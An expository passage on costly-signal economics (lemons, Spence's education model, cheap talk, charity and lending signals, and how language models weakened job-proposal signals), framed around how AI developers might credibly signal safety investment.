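# Costly signals of quality: resale value, binding commitments and AI developers' safety investment

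## Hidden quality and why claims alone do not reveal it

A costly signal is an action whose expense lets outsiders infer something they cannot see. A buyer may learn something about a washing machine from a long warranty that they could not learn from the salesman's praise, and an employer may learn something similar about an unfamiliar applicant from a hard degree. The study of such signals is part of the economics of asymmetric information, which deals with markets where one side knows more than the other. George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for their work on these markets. The theory starts with a buyer who cannot tell a good product from a bad one.

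### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analyzed the problem using the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a defective car). People who buy a new car do not know whether it is a good one. After driving it for a while, the owner has a fair idea, but a potential buyer does not. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which favors owners of lemons over owners of good cars.

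The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to the prize, reduces the argument to two levels of quality. To use invented numbers, suppose half the used cars are good and half are lemons. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner. A lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so if everyone could see the quality, every car would be sold.

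A buyer who cannot see a car's quality will pay at most the average value, $7,000. The owner of a good car values it at $8,000 and keeps it. Buyers realize this, so they conclude that any car still for sale is a lemon and offer no more than $4,000. Only the lemons sell, and for each good car left unsold, the owner and a buyer miss out on a $2,000 gain they could have shared.

Good sellers leave whenever their own valuation exceeds the average value to buyers. Write λ for the share of lemons, w_L and w_H for what a lemon and a good car are worth to a buyer, and v_H for what a good car is worth to its owner. The condition is then

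v_H > λ·w_L + (1 − λ)·w_H.

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 10,000 − 6,000λ, so good cars leave the market once lemons make up more than a third of the cars. If lemons are only a quarter, the average is $8,500 and all the cars sell. Even then, the owner of a good car gets $1,500 less than a well-informed buyer would pay, and the owner of a lemon gets $4,500 more.

The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own model, where no car sells at any price. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At a price of 2, every owner will sell, but the average quality is 1, so the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. If the price drops to 1.5, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw them, and the average remaining car is worth 1.125 to a buyer. At any price p up to 2, the cars on offer have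 an average quality of p/2 and are worth an average of 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than p. Akerlof used this to argue that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business that never takes place, as well as what cheated buyers lose.

Whether real markets unravel like this is less clear. Akerlof said he chose cars because they are easy to understand, not because the example is realistic, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that tests have had mixed results. In a 1982 study of second-hand pickup trucks, Bond found no support for the lemons hypothesis. Gibbons and Katz did find support in the labour market in 1991. Workers whom an employer had chosen to dismiss fared worse afterwards than similar workers whose firm had closed, as one would expect if other employers take a dismissal as a sign of low ability. The hypothesis is hard to test partly because markets have already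 developed ways to reduce the problem, and researchers usually observe them with those measures in place.

### Why every seller makes the same claim

The simplest defence for the owner of a good car is to say that it is good. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the standard game theory terms for analysing whether this helps. A *sender* knows its own *type*, a trait hidden from the *receiver*. The sender takes an observable action, the *signal*, and the receiver draws a conclusion from it and responds. In the car market, the seller is the sender, the buyer is the receiver, the type is "good" or "lemon", and the response is the price the buyer offers.

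A signal made only of words is called cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages". Such a claim costs the same, usually nothing, whether it is true or false.

Suppose that buyers did pay more to a seller who says "this car is sound". Saying so costs the owner of a lemon nothing, and he wants the higher price as much as anyone else, so he says it too. Buyers notice that every seller says it and go back to offering the price of an average car. A more elaborate claim would not help, because every seller would soon copy any wording that earned a better price. Sobel gives the general condition that free talk can inform the receiver only if different types of sender want different responses. Sellers of good and bad cars all want the same response, which is more money.

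Economists call this a *pooling outcome*. All types act alike, so the action reveals nothing about type. The outcome is stable because no sender gains by acting differently, given how receivers interpret what they see. In a *separating outcome*, different types act differently, so the receiver can infer the type from the action. Outcomes can also be mixed. If every good seller and a few of the bad ones do the same thing, a receiver who sees it should become more confident that the seller is good, but not certain.

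A claim can be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie, as an example from Farrell and Rabin shows. Sally knows her own ability, but a firm called Rayco considers high and low ability equally likely. It must give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. In one version, an able Sally prefers the demanding job (a payoff of 2, against 0) and a less able Sally prefers the undemanding one (1, against 0), so Rayco can simply ask about her ability. In another version, the demanding job pays better, so a less able Sally also gets 2 from it and only 1 from the undemanding job. Sally will then claim high ability whether or not she has it, and Rayco learns nothing from asking. Rayco's best policy is to give everyone the undemanding job, for an expected payoff to the firm of 1.5 against 0.5. An able Sally gets 0 even though she would have told the truth, which puts her in the same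 position as the owner of the good car.

When interests conflict only partly, vague statements can still be informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the sender then reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of an MIT course, gives a simple numerical version. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the receiver to believe it is 0.1 higher than it is. The most informative stable exchange uses just two statements, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", which lead the receiver to estimate 0.15 and 0.65 respectively. A sender at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both. A sender with lower quality finds the upper claim too great an exaggeration. Once the desired exaggeration reaches a quarter of the whole scale, even these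 two statements can no longer convey information.

Even a seller who cares only about making a sale can make a believable claim by comparing goods. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller gains nothing by misreporting which is better, so the buyer can believe the comparison, though not a claim that both are excellent. In this example, an honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds.

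These results assume that people lie whenever it benefits them. Farrell and Rabin concede that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests, and cite an experiment in which bargainers who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum for self-interested players. But a buyer who relies on this tendency is trusting the seller to be honest, and the buyer cannot observe the seller's honesty either.

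### Three remedies

If a receiver, such as a buyer, learns nothing from a sender's claim alone, he needs another reason to believe it. The receiver can inspect, the sender can do something that a low-quality sender would not copy, or the sender can stake something that is lost if the claim proves false.

**Inspection** can give buyers evidence for a seller's claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts verifiable information, which a sender can withhold but not lie about, with cheap talk, in which the sender can lie freely. Suppose equal numbers of cars are worth $10,000, $7,000 and $4,000 to buyers, and any owner can show a free mechanic's report. Buyers would at first pay the average, $7,000, for a car without a report, so owners of the best cars show theirs. The average value of the remaining cars falls to $5,500, so owners of the $7,000 cars show theirs too. Only the $4,000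 cars are left without reports, and buyers pay $4,000 for them. Sobel traces the argument to Grossman and Milgrom. It requires that buyers and sellers agree on what counts as better, and that the evidence exists. An owner who has never taken the car to a mechanic has no report to show, however good the car is. Some evidence also works in only one direction. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she plays at least this well but not that she can play no better.

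A costly action can distinguish high-quality senders from low-quality ones without direct inspection, provided that it is more expensive or difficult for a low-quality sender, relative to what he stands to gain. The classic case is Spence's model of education, in which studying is easier for more able people. If low-quality senders could take the action as easily as high-quality ones, observers could not use it to tell them apart, however expensive it was. A related worry is what *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls "fakeability", or how hard it is to send the signal successfully without doing what it is supposed to indicate.

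**A stake** is something the sender loses later if the claim is found to be false. The simplest form is a guarantee, which Akerlof observed moves the risk of poor quality from the buyer to the seller. He observed that a brand name does something similar, because disappointed customers can retaliate by buying elsewhere. Stakes are attractive to honest senders, who always bear the cost of a costly action but lose a stake only if their claim turns out to be false or someone wrongly decides that it was. A stake usually requires some inspection, because somebody must eventually be able to find out the truth.

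These categories overlap in practice. A warranty is a stake, but Sobel also lists it as a standard example of a costly signal, because a maker of unreliable goods expects to pay out on it more often.

### What AI developers know and others do not

Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are in much the same position as the owner of the used car. A developer knows roughly how much it invests in safety, including staff, money, forgone revenue and compute (the processing capacity used to train, study and run models). It also has a fair idea of how well the work is going. Customers, regulators and rivals mostly do not, and many of its own staff may see little beyond their own team. All of them make decisions that depend on this information, such as which product to buy, where to work, how strictly to regulate, or whether to slow down in the belief that competitors are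 being careful too. They also cannot assume that the developer wants what they want. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies' motives may diverge from those of the state where they are headquartered. Careful and careless developers both benefit from a reputation for care, so a developer's claim that it takes safety seriously is, on its own, evidence about as weak as a seller's claim that a car is sound.

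"Invests in safety" runs together three hidden things, and evidence about one of them may say little about the others.

The *amount* is how much the developer spends. It is the easiest of the three to measure, because the company has budgets, payrolls and compute logs that an auditor with access could check, although people would disagree about which projects count as safety work.

The quality of safety work is how much safer it makes the models. Two developers could spend the same sum, one on research that finds dangerous behaviour before release and the other on tests that any model would pass, and their accounts would look identical. A large budget is therefore weak evidence of good work, and a developer with a small budget may still do good work. A weakness in safety work may also stay hidden until a rare or novel situation exposes it, whereas a car buyer discovers a lemon by driving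 it.

The *intention* is whether the developer will keep up its safety work when that becomes expensive, for instance when a delay would mean losing the market to a rival. Because this concerns future behavior, an auditor who confirmed this year's spending and judged this year's research to be good would still not know what the company will do under pressure, and its managers may not know either.

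Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to statements about intentions. They ask whether the speaker would want the listener to believe the statement only if it is true, and whether the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. "I'm going to the second restaurant", said to a friend one wants to eat with, passes both. A promise of hard work in a joint enterprise can fail both. In their example, two partners each get 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does, while a partner who slacks beside a hard worker gets 8 and leaves the other with 5. Each wants the other to believe the promise whatever she plans to do herself, and each does better by slacking whether or not the other believes it. A developer's promise to protect its safety work when a rival pulls ahead looks much more like the promise of hard work. The developer would like regulators and competitors to believe it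 whether or not it means to keep it, and their belief may do little to make keeping it easier.

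## How a costly signal separates high quality from low

An employer learns little from applicants' claims to be capable, so Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what the employer could learn from what applicants do. He used "signal" for features that applicants can change at some cost, such as education, but not for fixed ones such as age. The cost includes time and effort as well as fees. Applicants study if the higher wage is worth that cost, and they need not think of themselves as signalling.

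### Spence's model

In Spence's example, some workers produce output worth 1 to an employer and others produce output worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. A unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. Education does not raise productivity in this example, so it can affect wages only through what employers infer from it.

Suppose employers believe that workers with at least y units of education produce 2 and that all others produce 1, and they pay wages to match. Wages rise by 1 at y units and are otherwise flat, so each worker chooses either zero or exactly y. Getting y units costs a less productive worker y, which isn't worthwhile if y is more than 1. It costs a more productive worker y/2, which is worthwhile if y is less than 2. For any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, which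 confirms the employers' belief.

Many thresholds meet this condition, and higher ones waste more. A threshold of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1, but it costs each productive worker 0.95 instead of 0.55. Spence pointed out that two groups with identical abilities could end up with different thresholds. If employers judge men by the record of earlier men, and women by the record of earlier women, men may face a threshold of 1.1 and women one of 1.9. Employers could not tell from experience that the difference is arbitrary.

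An education requirement can also persist without separating more productive workers from less productive ones. Suppose half the workers are more productive, and employers pay 1.5, the average productivity, to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. Even for a less productive worker, the education costs 0.4 and raises the wage by 0.5, so everyone gets it and employers learn nothing from it. This pooling outcome could arise even if education cost both groups the same.

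In Spence's model, education can separate more productive workers from less productive ones only if it costs the more productive less, and it must also be available in suitable amounts. If it came only in blocks of one unit or three, neither amount would separate the two groups. One unit would cost the less productive workers no more than they stood to gain, and three units would cost the more productive 1.5 for a raise of 1.

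### A worked case with firms

The same reasoning applies to firms. Suppose a firm gains 100 if buyers believe it is good and nothing if they believe it is bad, whatever its actual quality. Each unit of signal, such as an hour of public demonstrations, costs a good firm 1 and a bad firm 2, because the bad firm needs twice as much preparation. If buyers trust any firm that sends a given number of units, the firms' gains after paying for the signal are as follows.

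| Units of signal | Good firm | Bad firm that copies |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 75 | 25 | −50 |
| 100 | 0 | −100 |
| 120 | −20 | −140 |

At 40 units, bad firms still profit from copying, so buyers can't trust the signal. From 50 units upward, copying no longer pays (at exactly 50 a bad firm breaks even, and we can assume it doesn't copy). Above 100 units, even good firms stop signaling. The signal therefore separates good firms from bad only between 50 and 100 units, and the cheapest signal that does so costs a good firm 50, half of what it gains.

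Good firms may still wish that the signal did not exist. If nobody signalled, an outcome called pooling, buyers would pay every firm the average value, which is 100g when a share g of firms are good. A good firm keeps 50 under the cheapest separating signal, so it prefers pooling when g is above one half. For example, if 80% of firms are good, pooling gives every firm 80, while separation gives good firms 50 and bad firms nothing.

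A single good firm still can't do better by refusing to signal. Once buyers expect good firms to send 50 units, they treat a firm that sends none as bad, and it gets nothing. The signal can leave every firm in the market worse off, even though each good firm is right to send it.

Spence showed that, in general, a good type can gain from separation, compared with no signalling, only if the share of bad types is larger than the good type's cost per unit of the signal divided by the bad type's. In the worked case that ratio is 1/2. If a unit cost a bad firm 10 instead of 2, ten units would be enough to deter it, and good firms would gain if more than a tenth of firms were bad.

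This comparison counts only what firms receive, and in the worked case the signal only changes who gets the buyers' money. Information is worth more when it changes what people do. In the used-car market with equal numbers of good cars and lemons, the good cars do not sell without a signal, so even a fairly expensive signal could leave buyers and sellers better off overall.

### Equal costs and unequal gains

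A signal that costs all firms the same can still separate them if good firms gain more from being believed. Suppose each unit of the signal costs every firm 1, and buyers' trust is worth 100 to a good firm but only 40 to a bad one. A bad firm will spend at most 40 on the signal and a good firm up to 100, so a signal of 41 units separates them. Both this case and the one where the signal costs bad firms more rely on *differential cost*, the extra cost, relative to the gain, that a low-quality sender bears for the same signal.

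Advertising is the standard example. Many advertisements contain almost no information about the product, but Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that consumers can still learn something from the fact that a firm pays for them. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts formalized the idea in 1986. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2012), in *Charity as a substitute for reputation*, describe such spending as "money burning", an upfront expense that only a high-quality seller can earn back in the long run.

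Suppose a launch campaign persuades 1,000 people to try a new café, and each visit earns the café $5. If the food is good, the average customer comes back four times, and the campaign brings in $25,000. If the food is bad, nobody returns, and it brings in $5,000. A campaign that visibly costs $10,000 is therefore worth paying for only if the food is good. The advertisement could show nothing but the café's name and still signal good food, as long as people can see roughly what the campaign cost and the owner cannot get the money back, for instance by reselling what he bought.

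The argument works only if customers discover the quality after buying and can then buy again. It is weak for a roadside restaurant that few people pass twice. It is also weaker if bad food is much cheaper to make. If the bad café earned $15 on each first visit, it would earn $15,000 from the $10,000 campaign, so it would run the campaign too. At $25 or more per visit, no campaign that a good café could afford would deter the bad one.

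The low-quality sender can even have more to gain from the start, as in the used-car example. Being believed is worth $2,000 to the owner of a good car and $6,000 to the owner of a lemon, who would get $10,000 instead of $4,000. To separate the two, a signal that the good car's owner is willing to pay for must cost the lemon's owner at least three times as much. Twice as much was enough in the worked case with firms, but it would not be enough here.

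### How much of the gain the signal burns

In the worked case, the cheapest separating signal uses up half of what a good firm gains. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculated this share for a continuous range of types by dividing what a sender spends on the signal by what he would gain if he could prove his type for free. Their answer depends on two elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity for a 1% change in another.

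The *benefit elasticity*, β, is the percentage by which a sender's reward rises when receivers rate his type 1% higher. It is large where the best-rated get far more than the merely good. The *strain elasticity*, σ, is the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when the sender's true type is 1% higher. It is large where quality makes the signal much easier to send. If both elasticities are constant, every type burns the same share of its gain:

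share burned = β/(β + σ).

If β and σ are both 1, senders burn 50%. If β is 3 and σ is 1, they burn 75%, because competition for a high rating is fiercer. If β is 1 and σ is 3, they burn 25%.

The formula follows from requiring that no sender wants to pass for someone slightly better. Suppose a sender has type θ, and a rating of θ is worth sθ^β to him, where s is the stakes. Sending signal a costs him D(a)·θ^(−σ), where D(a) is the signal's difficulty, which is the same for all senders.

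Now take a sender of some type t. A slightly higher rating would bring him extra benefit at the rate sβt^(β−1). To keep him from claiming it, the signal must become more difficult at a rate that costs him exactly as much. Since his own cost is difficulty times t^(−σ), difficulty must rise at the rate sβt^(β+σ−1). Adding up these steps from type 0 to type θ gives a total difficulty of

D = s·β/(β + σ)·θ^(β+σ).

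Multiplying by θ^(−σ) gives what type θ actually pays, which is β/(β + σ) times sθ^β, his whole gain.

The share of the benefit that good firms spend on signaling doesn't depend on the stakes or on how hard the signal is to send, because firms adjust how much of it they send. If the unit costs in the worked case doubled to 2 for a good firm and 4 for a bad one, 25 units would be enough to deter bad firms and would still cost a good firm 50. If buyers' trust became worth 200 instead of 100, good firms would spend 100, which is still half. Frankel and Kartik draw the same conclusion about university admissions tests. Making a test harder or easier for everyone may change how students prepare without changing the share of the benefit that preparation uses up. A test that gave able students a bigger advantage would reduce that share.

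More competition increases the waste. Frankel and Kartik consider a contest in which the prize goes to whichever contestant the judges rate highest. If types are spread evenly and σ is 1, each of N contestants wastes (N − 1)/N of his expected gain. That is half with two contestants and 90% with ten. If the prizes are identical and the number of similar contestants grows, the share approaches 100%.

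The formula requires several assumptions. Types must run continuously from zero upward, and each type must send a different signal, since waste can be lower when some types send the same one. The cost of a signal must equal its difficulty, which is the same for everyone, multiplied by a strain that depends only on the sender's type. The signal must have no value in itself, and senders must differ in only one hidden trait. An admissions test violates this last assumption if some students are good at tests for reasons unrelated to ability.

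Rough estimates of the elasticities still give bounds on the share of their gain that senders use up in signaling, though Frankel and Kartik do not claim that real elasticities are constant. If β is 2 and σ is between 1 and 3, that share is between 40% and 67%.

Signalling can be worthwhile even when it wastes much of the surplus. In an extension of the model, employers invest more in workers they believe to be better, so a mistake about a worker's type also wastes the employer's investment. If workers differ enough, separation is then better than pooling, in which employers treat them all alike. With β and σ both equal to 2, for example, signalling wastes half of the surplus, and it is worthwhile only if the standard deviation of workers' types is larger than their average.

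### The handicap principle and its critics

Biologists developed a related theory to explain why animals' displays are often reliable even though the animals could gain by exaggerating. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that an extravagant ornament, such as a peacock's tail, is believable because it is a handicap that only a fit male can bear. Many biologists resisted the idea until Alan Grafen published a game-theoretic model in 1990. In Grafen's model, as in Spence's, a stronger signal is less of a burden, relative to its benefit, for a high-quality sender. In other models, senders differ in how much they gain from a response. Loud begging may take every chick in a nest the same effort, but food is worth more to a hungry chick, so the hungriest call loudest.

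Critics of the handicap principle mostly accept that the trade-off must differ between types, but object to the further idea that a signal is honest because it is wasteful. Thomas Getty showed that Grafen's proof assumes that costs and benefits are additive, as they are for someone who spends money to make money. An animal's reproductive success is closer to the product of survival and mating success, since a male needs both.

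Suppose a large tail raises the number of matings a surviving male can expect from 2 to 4, but lowers every male's chance of survival by 0.25. A male's expected matings are his chance of survival multiplied by the number he can expect if he survives. A strong male's chance of survival falls from 0.8 to 0.55, so his expected matings rise from 1.6 to 2.2. A weak male's chance falls from 0.4 to 0.15, so his expected matings fall from 0.8 to 0.6. Only the strong male benefits from growing a large tail, even though both lose the same amount of survival. If the loss in survival were instead subtracted from the gain in matings, both males would face the same trade-off and make the same choice.

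Szabolcs Számadó and others took the criticism further by asking who has to bear the signal's cost. In the worked case, bad firms are deterred by the 100 they would each have to spend to copy the signal, which none of them ever spends. The 50 that each good firm spends does not deter them. If a unit cost a good firm 0.01 instead of 1, the same 50 units would separate the types just as well, and the good firm would pay only 0.5. Dustin Penn and Számadó have argued that natural selection favours efficient signals, which cost high-quality animals little but are prohibitive for low-quality ones. They proposed abandoning the handicap principle because they found no evidence that selection favours waste. Frankel and Kartik note that Zahavi himself had moved toward differences in marginal cost by 1977, and that signals of this kind correspond to a high σ in their formula.

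In *Pervasive signaling*, Bernheim and Bodoh-Creed (2023) review the biological models and report that honest senders can signal at no cost when there are only a few distinct types of sender. When types form a continuum, this is possible only in unusual cases. Each sender then has a neighbour who is almost as good and can send almost the same signal at almost the same cost, so the better one has to incur some cost to distinguish itself.

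Bernheim and Bodoh-Creed found an exception in which the total waste from signaling shrinks toward zero as receivers observe more actions. Suppose rich people would buy somewhat better clothes, furniture and holidays even if nobody were watching. An impostor trying to look much richer than he is must overspend on every visible purchase, and the total soon exceeds anything he could gain. An honest sender therefore needs to depart only slightly from what he would have chosen anyway. This result requires higher-quality senders to prefer more of each action for its own sake. In Frankel and Kartik's model, by contrast, nobody would send any signal if nobody were watching. The waste may also persist if the audience grows fast enough, because a larger audience increases the reward for impressing people.

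A receiver can judge how much to believe a signal by comparing what a low-quality sender would have had to spend on it with what he would have gained. The amount the actual sender spent is a poor measure, because an expensive signal can be worthless if a low-quality sender would also have profited from sending it, and a cheap one can be convincing if he would not have.

### Charity on eBay

Few empirical studies test both whether a signal meets the conditions for separation and whether buyers respond to it. Elfenbein and colleagues attempted both with data from eBay, where buyers cannot inspect the goods and some sellers misdescribe them. Since 2003, its Giving Works program had let sellers pledge 10% to 100% of a sale to charity. A partner organisation collected the donation automatically, so sellers could not back out.

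A donation could reassure even a buyer who doesn't care about the charity, if people who enjoy giving are also less likely to cheat. Suppose an item is worth $100 if it works and nothing if it's faulty, 20% of the sellers who don't donate are careless, and half of what careless sellers sell is faulty. A buyer who trusts donors completely should then pay $10 more for an item from one of them. If the donation is $12 and a generous seller gets $5 worth of satisfaction from making it, her net cost is $7 and she gains $3. A careless seller who takes no pleasure in giving would lose $2 by copying her. The donation therefore separates the two kinds of seller only if the premium is between the generous seller's net cost of $7 and the full $12.

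To measure the premium, Elfenbein and colleagues looked for sellers who had listed the same item several times with and without a donation, or with donations of different sizes. They found 22,610 groups of these listings, containing 162,505 listings by 5,015 sellers. Comparing listings within a group holds the seller and the product fixed, so the difference in results should reflect the donation. A third of the listings in the sample sold. On average, a donation raised the chance of a sale by 10 percentage points and the highest bid by about 4%.

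The effect was much larger for newcomers. Among the quarter of listings whose sellers had the shortest records (feedback scores below 30), a donation raised the chance of a sale by 38.5 percentage points and the highest bid by about 17%. Even a 10% donation raised these sellers' chance of a sale by 12 points. For the sellers with the longest records, the benefits were less than a quarter as large. This pattern is consistent with buyers using donations to judge sellers they otherwise know little about.

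The other two tests concern the signal itself. Of 2.7 million sales, about 1.1% led to an unresolved complaint by the buyer. Sellers who attached a donation to everything they sold had a complaint rate about 40% lower than sellers who rarely did so, after adjusting for feedback, price and type of product. The researchers also calculated that a purely selfish seller who always gave 10% would have earned about 94% of what he could have earned without donating, or 96% if he was new. The premium was therefore too small to make donating profitable for him, as separation requires.

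That calculation covers only a single sale, however. A new seller with a lot of stock might donate at a loss to collect good feedback quickly, and the authors could not rule out that this would pay. Buyers may also simply like charity. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation, Altruism, and the Benefits of Seller Charity in an Online Marketplace*, by Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, found that donations helped sellers at every level of experience immediately after Hurricane Katrina, which suggests that some buyers were paying for the good cause. A taste for charity does not by itself explain why newcomers benefited so much more, but the researchers did not assign experience at random, so newcomers may differ from established sellers in other ways.

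The same researchers also studied sellers who promised in their listings to give to charity, with no one to collect the money. *Does cheap talk affect market outcomes?* reports that these listings were less likely to sell, but fetched higher prices when they did. These sellers also had lower quality ratings than those who made verifiable promises.

### Interest rates that borrowers propose

A signal can also be costly without any payment, because it lowers the chance of making a deal. Kawai, Onishi and Uetake (2021), in *Signaling in Online Credit Markets*, studied lending between May and October 2008 on Prosper.com, a website where individuals lend to one another. Borrowers asked for up to $25,000 and posted the highest interest rate they would pay. Lenders then bid to fund parts of each loan, often just $50 each, and competition could push the final rate below the posted maximum. Almost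 all the borrowers (97%) were new to the site, so they had no reputation there.

Any borrower can post a low maximum rate, but doing so makes it less likely that enough lenders will bid. That risk matters less to a borrower who can go to a bank. To use invented numbers, suppose a low maximum gives a borrower a 50% chance of a loan at 14%, and a high one gives her a 90% chance of a loan at 18%. Someone who could otherwise borrow at 19% does better with the low maximum, paying 16.5% on average instead of 18.1%. Someone whose only alternative charges 35% does better with the high one, paying 19.7% on average instead of 24.5%. If people with good alternatives are also more likely to repay, lenders can treat a low maximum as some evidence that the borrower will repay.

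Kawai and colleagues found that borrowers who posted higher maximum rates were more likely to get a loan but paid more interest on it. They were also more likely to default than borrowers who had posted lower maximums and ended up paying the same rate. A high interest rate can itself make a loan harder to repay, so the comparison holds the final rate fixed. The posted maximum then has no direct effect on what the borrower owes, and the remaining difference in defaults suggests that the borrowers themselves differed.

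The researchers then ran an online experiment to see whether people draw this inference. They showed participants real loan listings, varied the maximum rate at random, and asked how creditworthy each borrower seemed. On average, participants judged the borrower less creditworthy when the same listing had a higher maximum rate.

Kawai and colleagues estimated the signal's value by fitting a model of borrowers and lenders to the loans and simulating the market without the signal, so their figures depend on the model as well as the data. They estimated that hidden information destroyed up to 34% of the total gains from lending that were possible if lenders knew everything borrowers knew. Signalling recovered up to 78% of that loss in some parts of the market, but in others it made total gains smaller than if lenders had treated all borrowers alike.

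## When costly signals stop working

### Imitation becomes cheap

In the worked case with two kinds of firm, 50 units of signal separate good firms from bad because a unit costs a bad firm 2 and a good firm 1. A technology that makes every unit cheaper does not necessarily end the separation, because buyers can ask for more units. The separation does end if a unit comes to cost both kinds of firm the same. It can also end if the signal has a ceiling. Suppose no firm can send more than 100 units, and the cost per unit falls to 0.2 for a good firm and 0.4 for a bad one. A bad firm can then send the maximum signal for 40 and gain 100.

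Job applications can have both problems, because a language model helps weak writers most and a letter can only fit a job so well. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, where clients post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their sample covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They split the sample at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

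The researchers had a language model grade how well each proposal fitted its job, using nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had evidently read the post, and these counted double. The other four were more general, such as grammar. A proposal that nearly duplicated another by the same freelancer got no credit for tailoring. The researchers also measured how long applicants took between opening the post and submitting the proposal, which averaged a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

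Before ChatGPT, a proposal score one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as a $26 price cut. The same freelancer scored higher on proposals that took longer to write, and freelancers who spent longer on a proposal were more likely to do the job well once hired. In applications from March 2024 onward, the same improvement in score was equivalent to a price cut of only about $15. Among proposals written with an AI tool that the site introduced in 2023, those with higher scores tended to take less time. Scores also no longer predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job successfully.

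Other things changed on the site too. Applications per job, for example, more than doubled. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model like Spence's to data from before ChatGPT. They then simulated the same market without informative proposals, so that clients could judge freelancers only by price and visible facts such as ratings. In the simulation, clients hire freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers do worse because they tend to have higher costs, which hurts them when price matters more, and because the visible facts explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Wages fall by 5%, which leaves clients about as well off despite the weaker hires.

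Nobody has observed those changes in who gets hired. They apply to a market where proposals carry no information, but clients in 2024 still gave proposals some weight.

The AI tool can still help the individual applicant. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that access to the tool on the same site made letters better tailored, especially those of weaker writers, and raised the chance of a reply from the client. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most, but the better letters brought no more interviews, because the improvement was mainly in standardised passages that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

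Recruiters can only do that if they can tell which letters those are, but clients on Freelancer.com cannot see who used the tool. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when readers do know. Its 280 participants imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John and then receiving a message from him. Half saw a label saying that he had written parts of it with AI's help. Readers of a thank-you message rated John's warmth at 5.59 out of 7 without the label and 4.76 with it. For an apology, the ratings were 5.83 and 4.75.

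When John bragged or blamed the participant, readers who saw the label rated him slightly warmer, though the difference could be chance. In a smaller study, the researchers asked how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to send each message. Participants judged the warm person clearly more likely to send an apology without the label, but judged both equally likely to send one with it. Readers seem to treat a labelled message as weak evidence about its sender, whether the message would otherwise make the sender look good or bad.

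ChatGPT generated every message in both studies, whether or not the message was labeled. Readers who saw no label gave John full credit for words that had taken nobody any effort. Once readers grow suspicious, they discount everyone's letters, including those from people who still do the work of writing their own.

### Rich senders outspend good ones

A signal can also fail because it measures how much the sender can afford. A thousand dollars is a smaller sacrifice for a rich firm than for one that may not make its payroll, so the cost that matters in the two-type case depends on wealth as well as quality.

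Suppose the bad firm is rich and each unit of the signal costs it the equivalent of 0.5 instead of 2, while the good firm is poor and still pays 1. At 50 units, the bad firm spends 25 to gain 100. Buyers would have to require 200 units to deter it, but the good firm will not send more than 100. No requirement can therefore exclude the bad firm without also excluding the good one, and only the bad firm would meet a requirement between 100 and 200 units.

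Real markets usually contain all four combinations. Suppose they are equally common, and buyers pay each firm 100 times the probability that it is good, based on what they have seen it do. The table shows what each firm keeps after paying for the signal, under a low and a high requirement.

| Firm | Cost per unit | 60 units required | 150 units required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and poor | 1 | 7 | 33 (does not send) |
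| Good and rich | 0.25 | 52 | 63 |
| Bad and poor | 2 | 0 (does not send) | 33 (does not send) |
| Bad and rich | 0.5 | 37 | 33 (does not send) |

With 60 units required, only the poor bad firms don't signal. Two thirds of the firms that signal are good, so buyers pay each of them 67. After the cost of signaling, a rich bad firm keeps 37 and a poor good firm keeps 7. Raising the requirement to 150 deters the rich bad firms, so buyers can trust any firm that signals. But the poor good firms stop signaling too, and buyers pay them the same as bad ones.

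Buyers who can see a firm's wealth can partly correct for it by judging the firm's spending relative to that wealth. Similarly, a $1,000 gift is stronger evidence of generosity when it comes from a student than from a banker. The correction is harder when wealth is hidden, or when being good helps firms become rich.

### The best senders stop signalling

The best senders often signal less than others, although in the standard model they signal at least as much. For example, the newly rich display their money, while families with old money do not. In *Too cool for school?*, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) explained this as *countersignalling*, in which the best senders deliberately leave out a signal that middling ones send.

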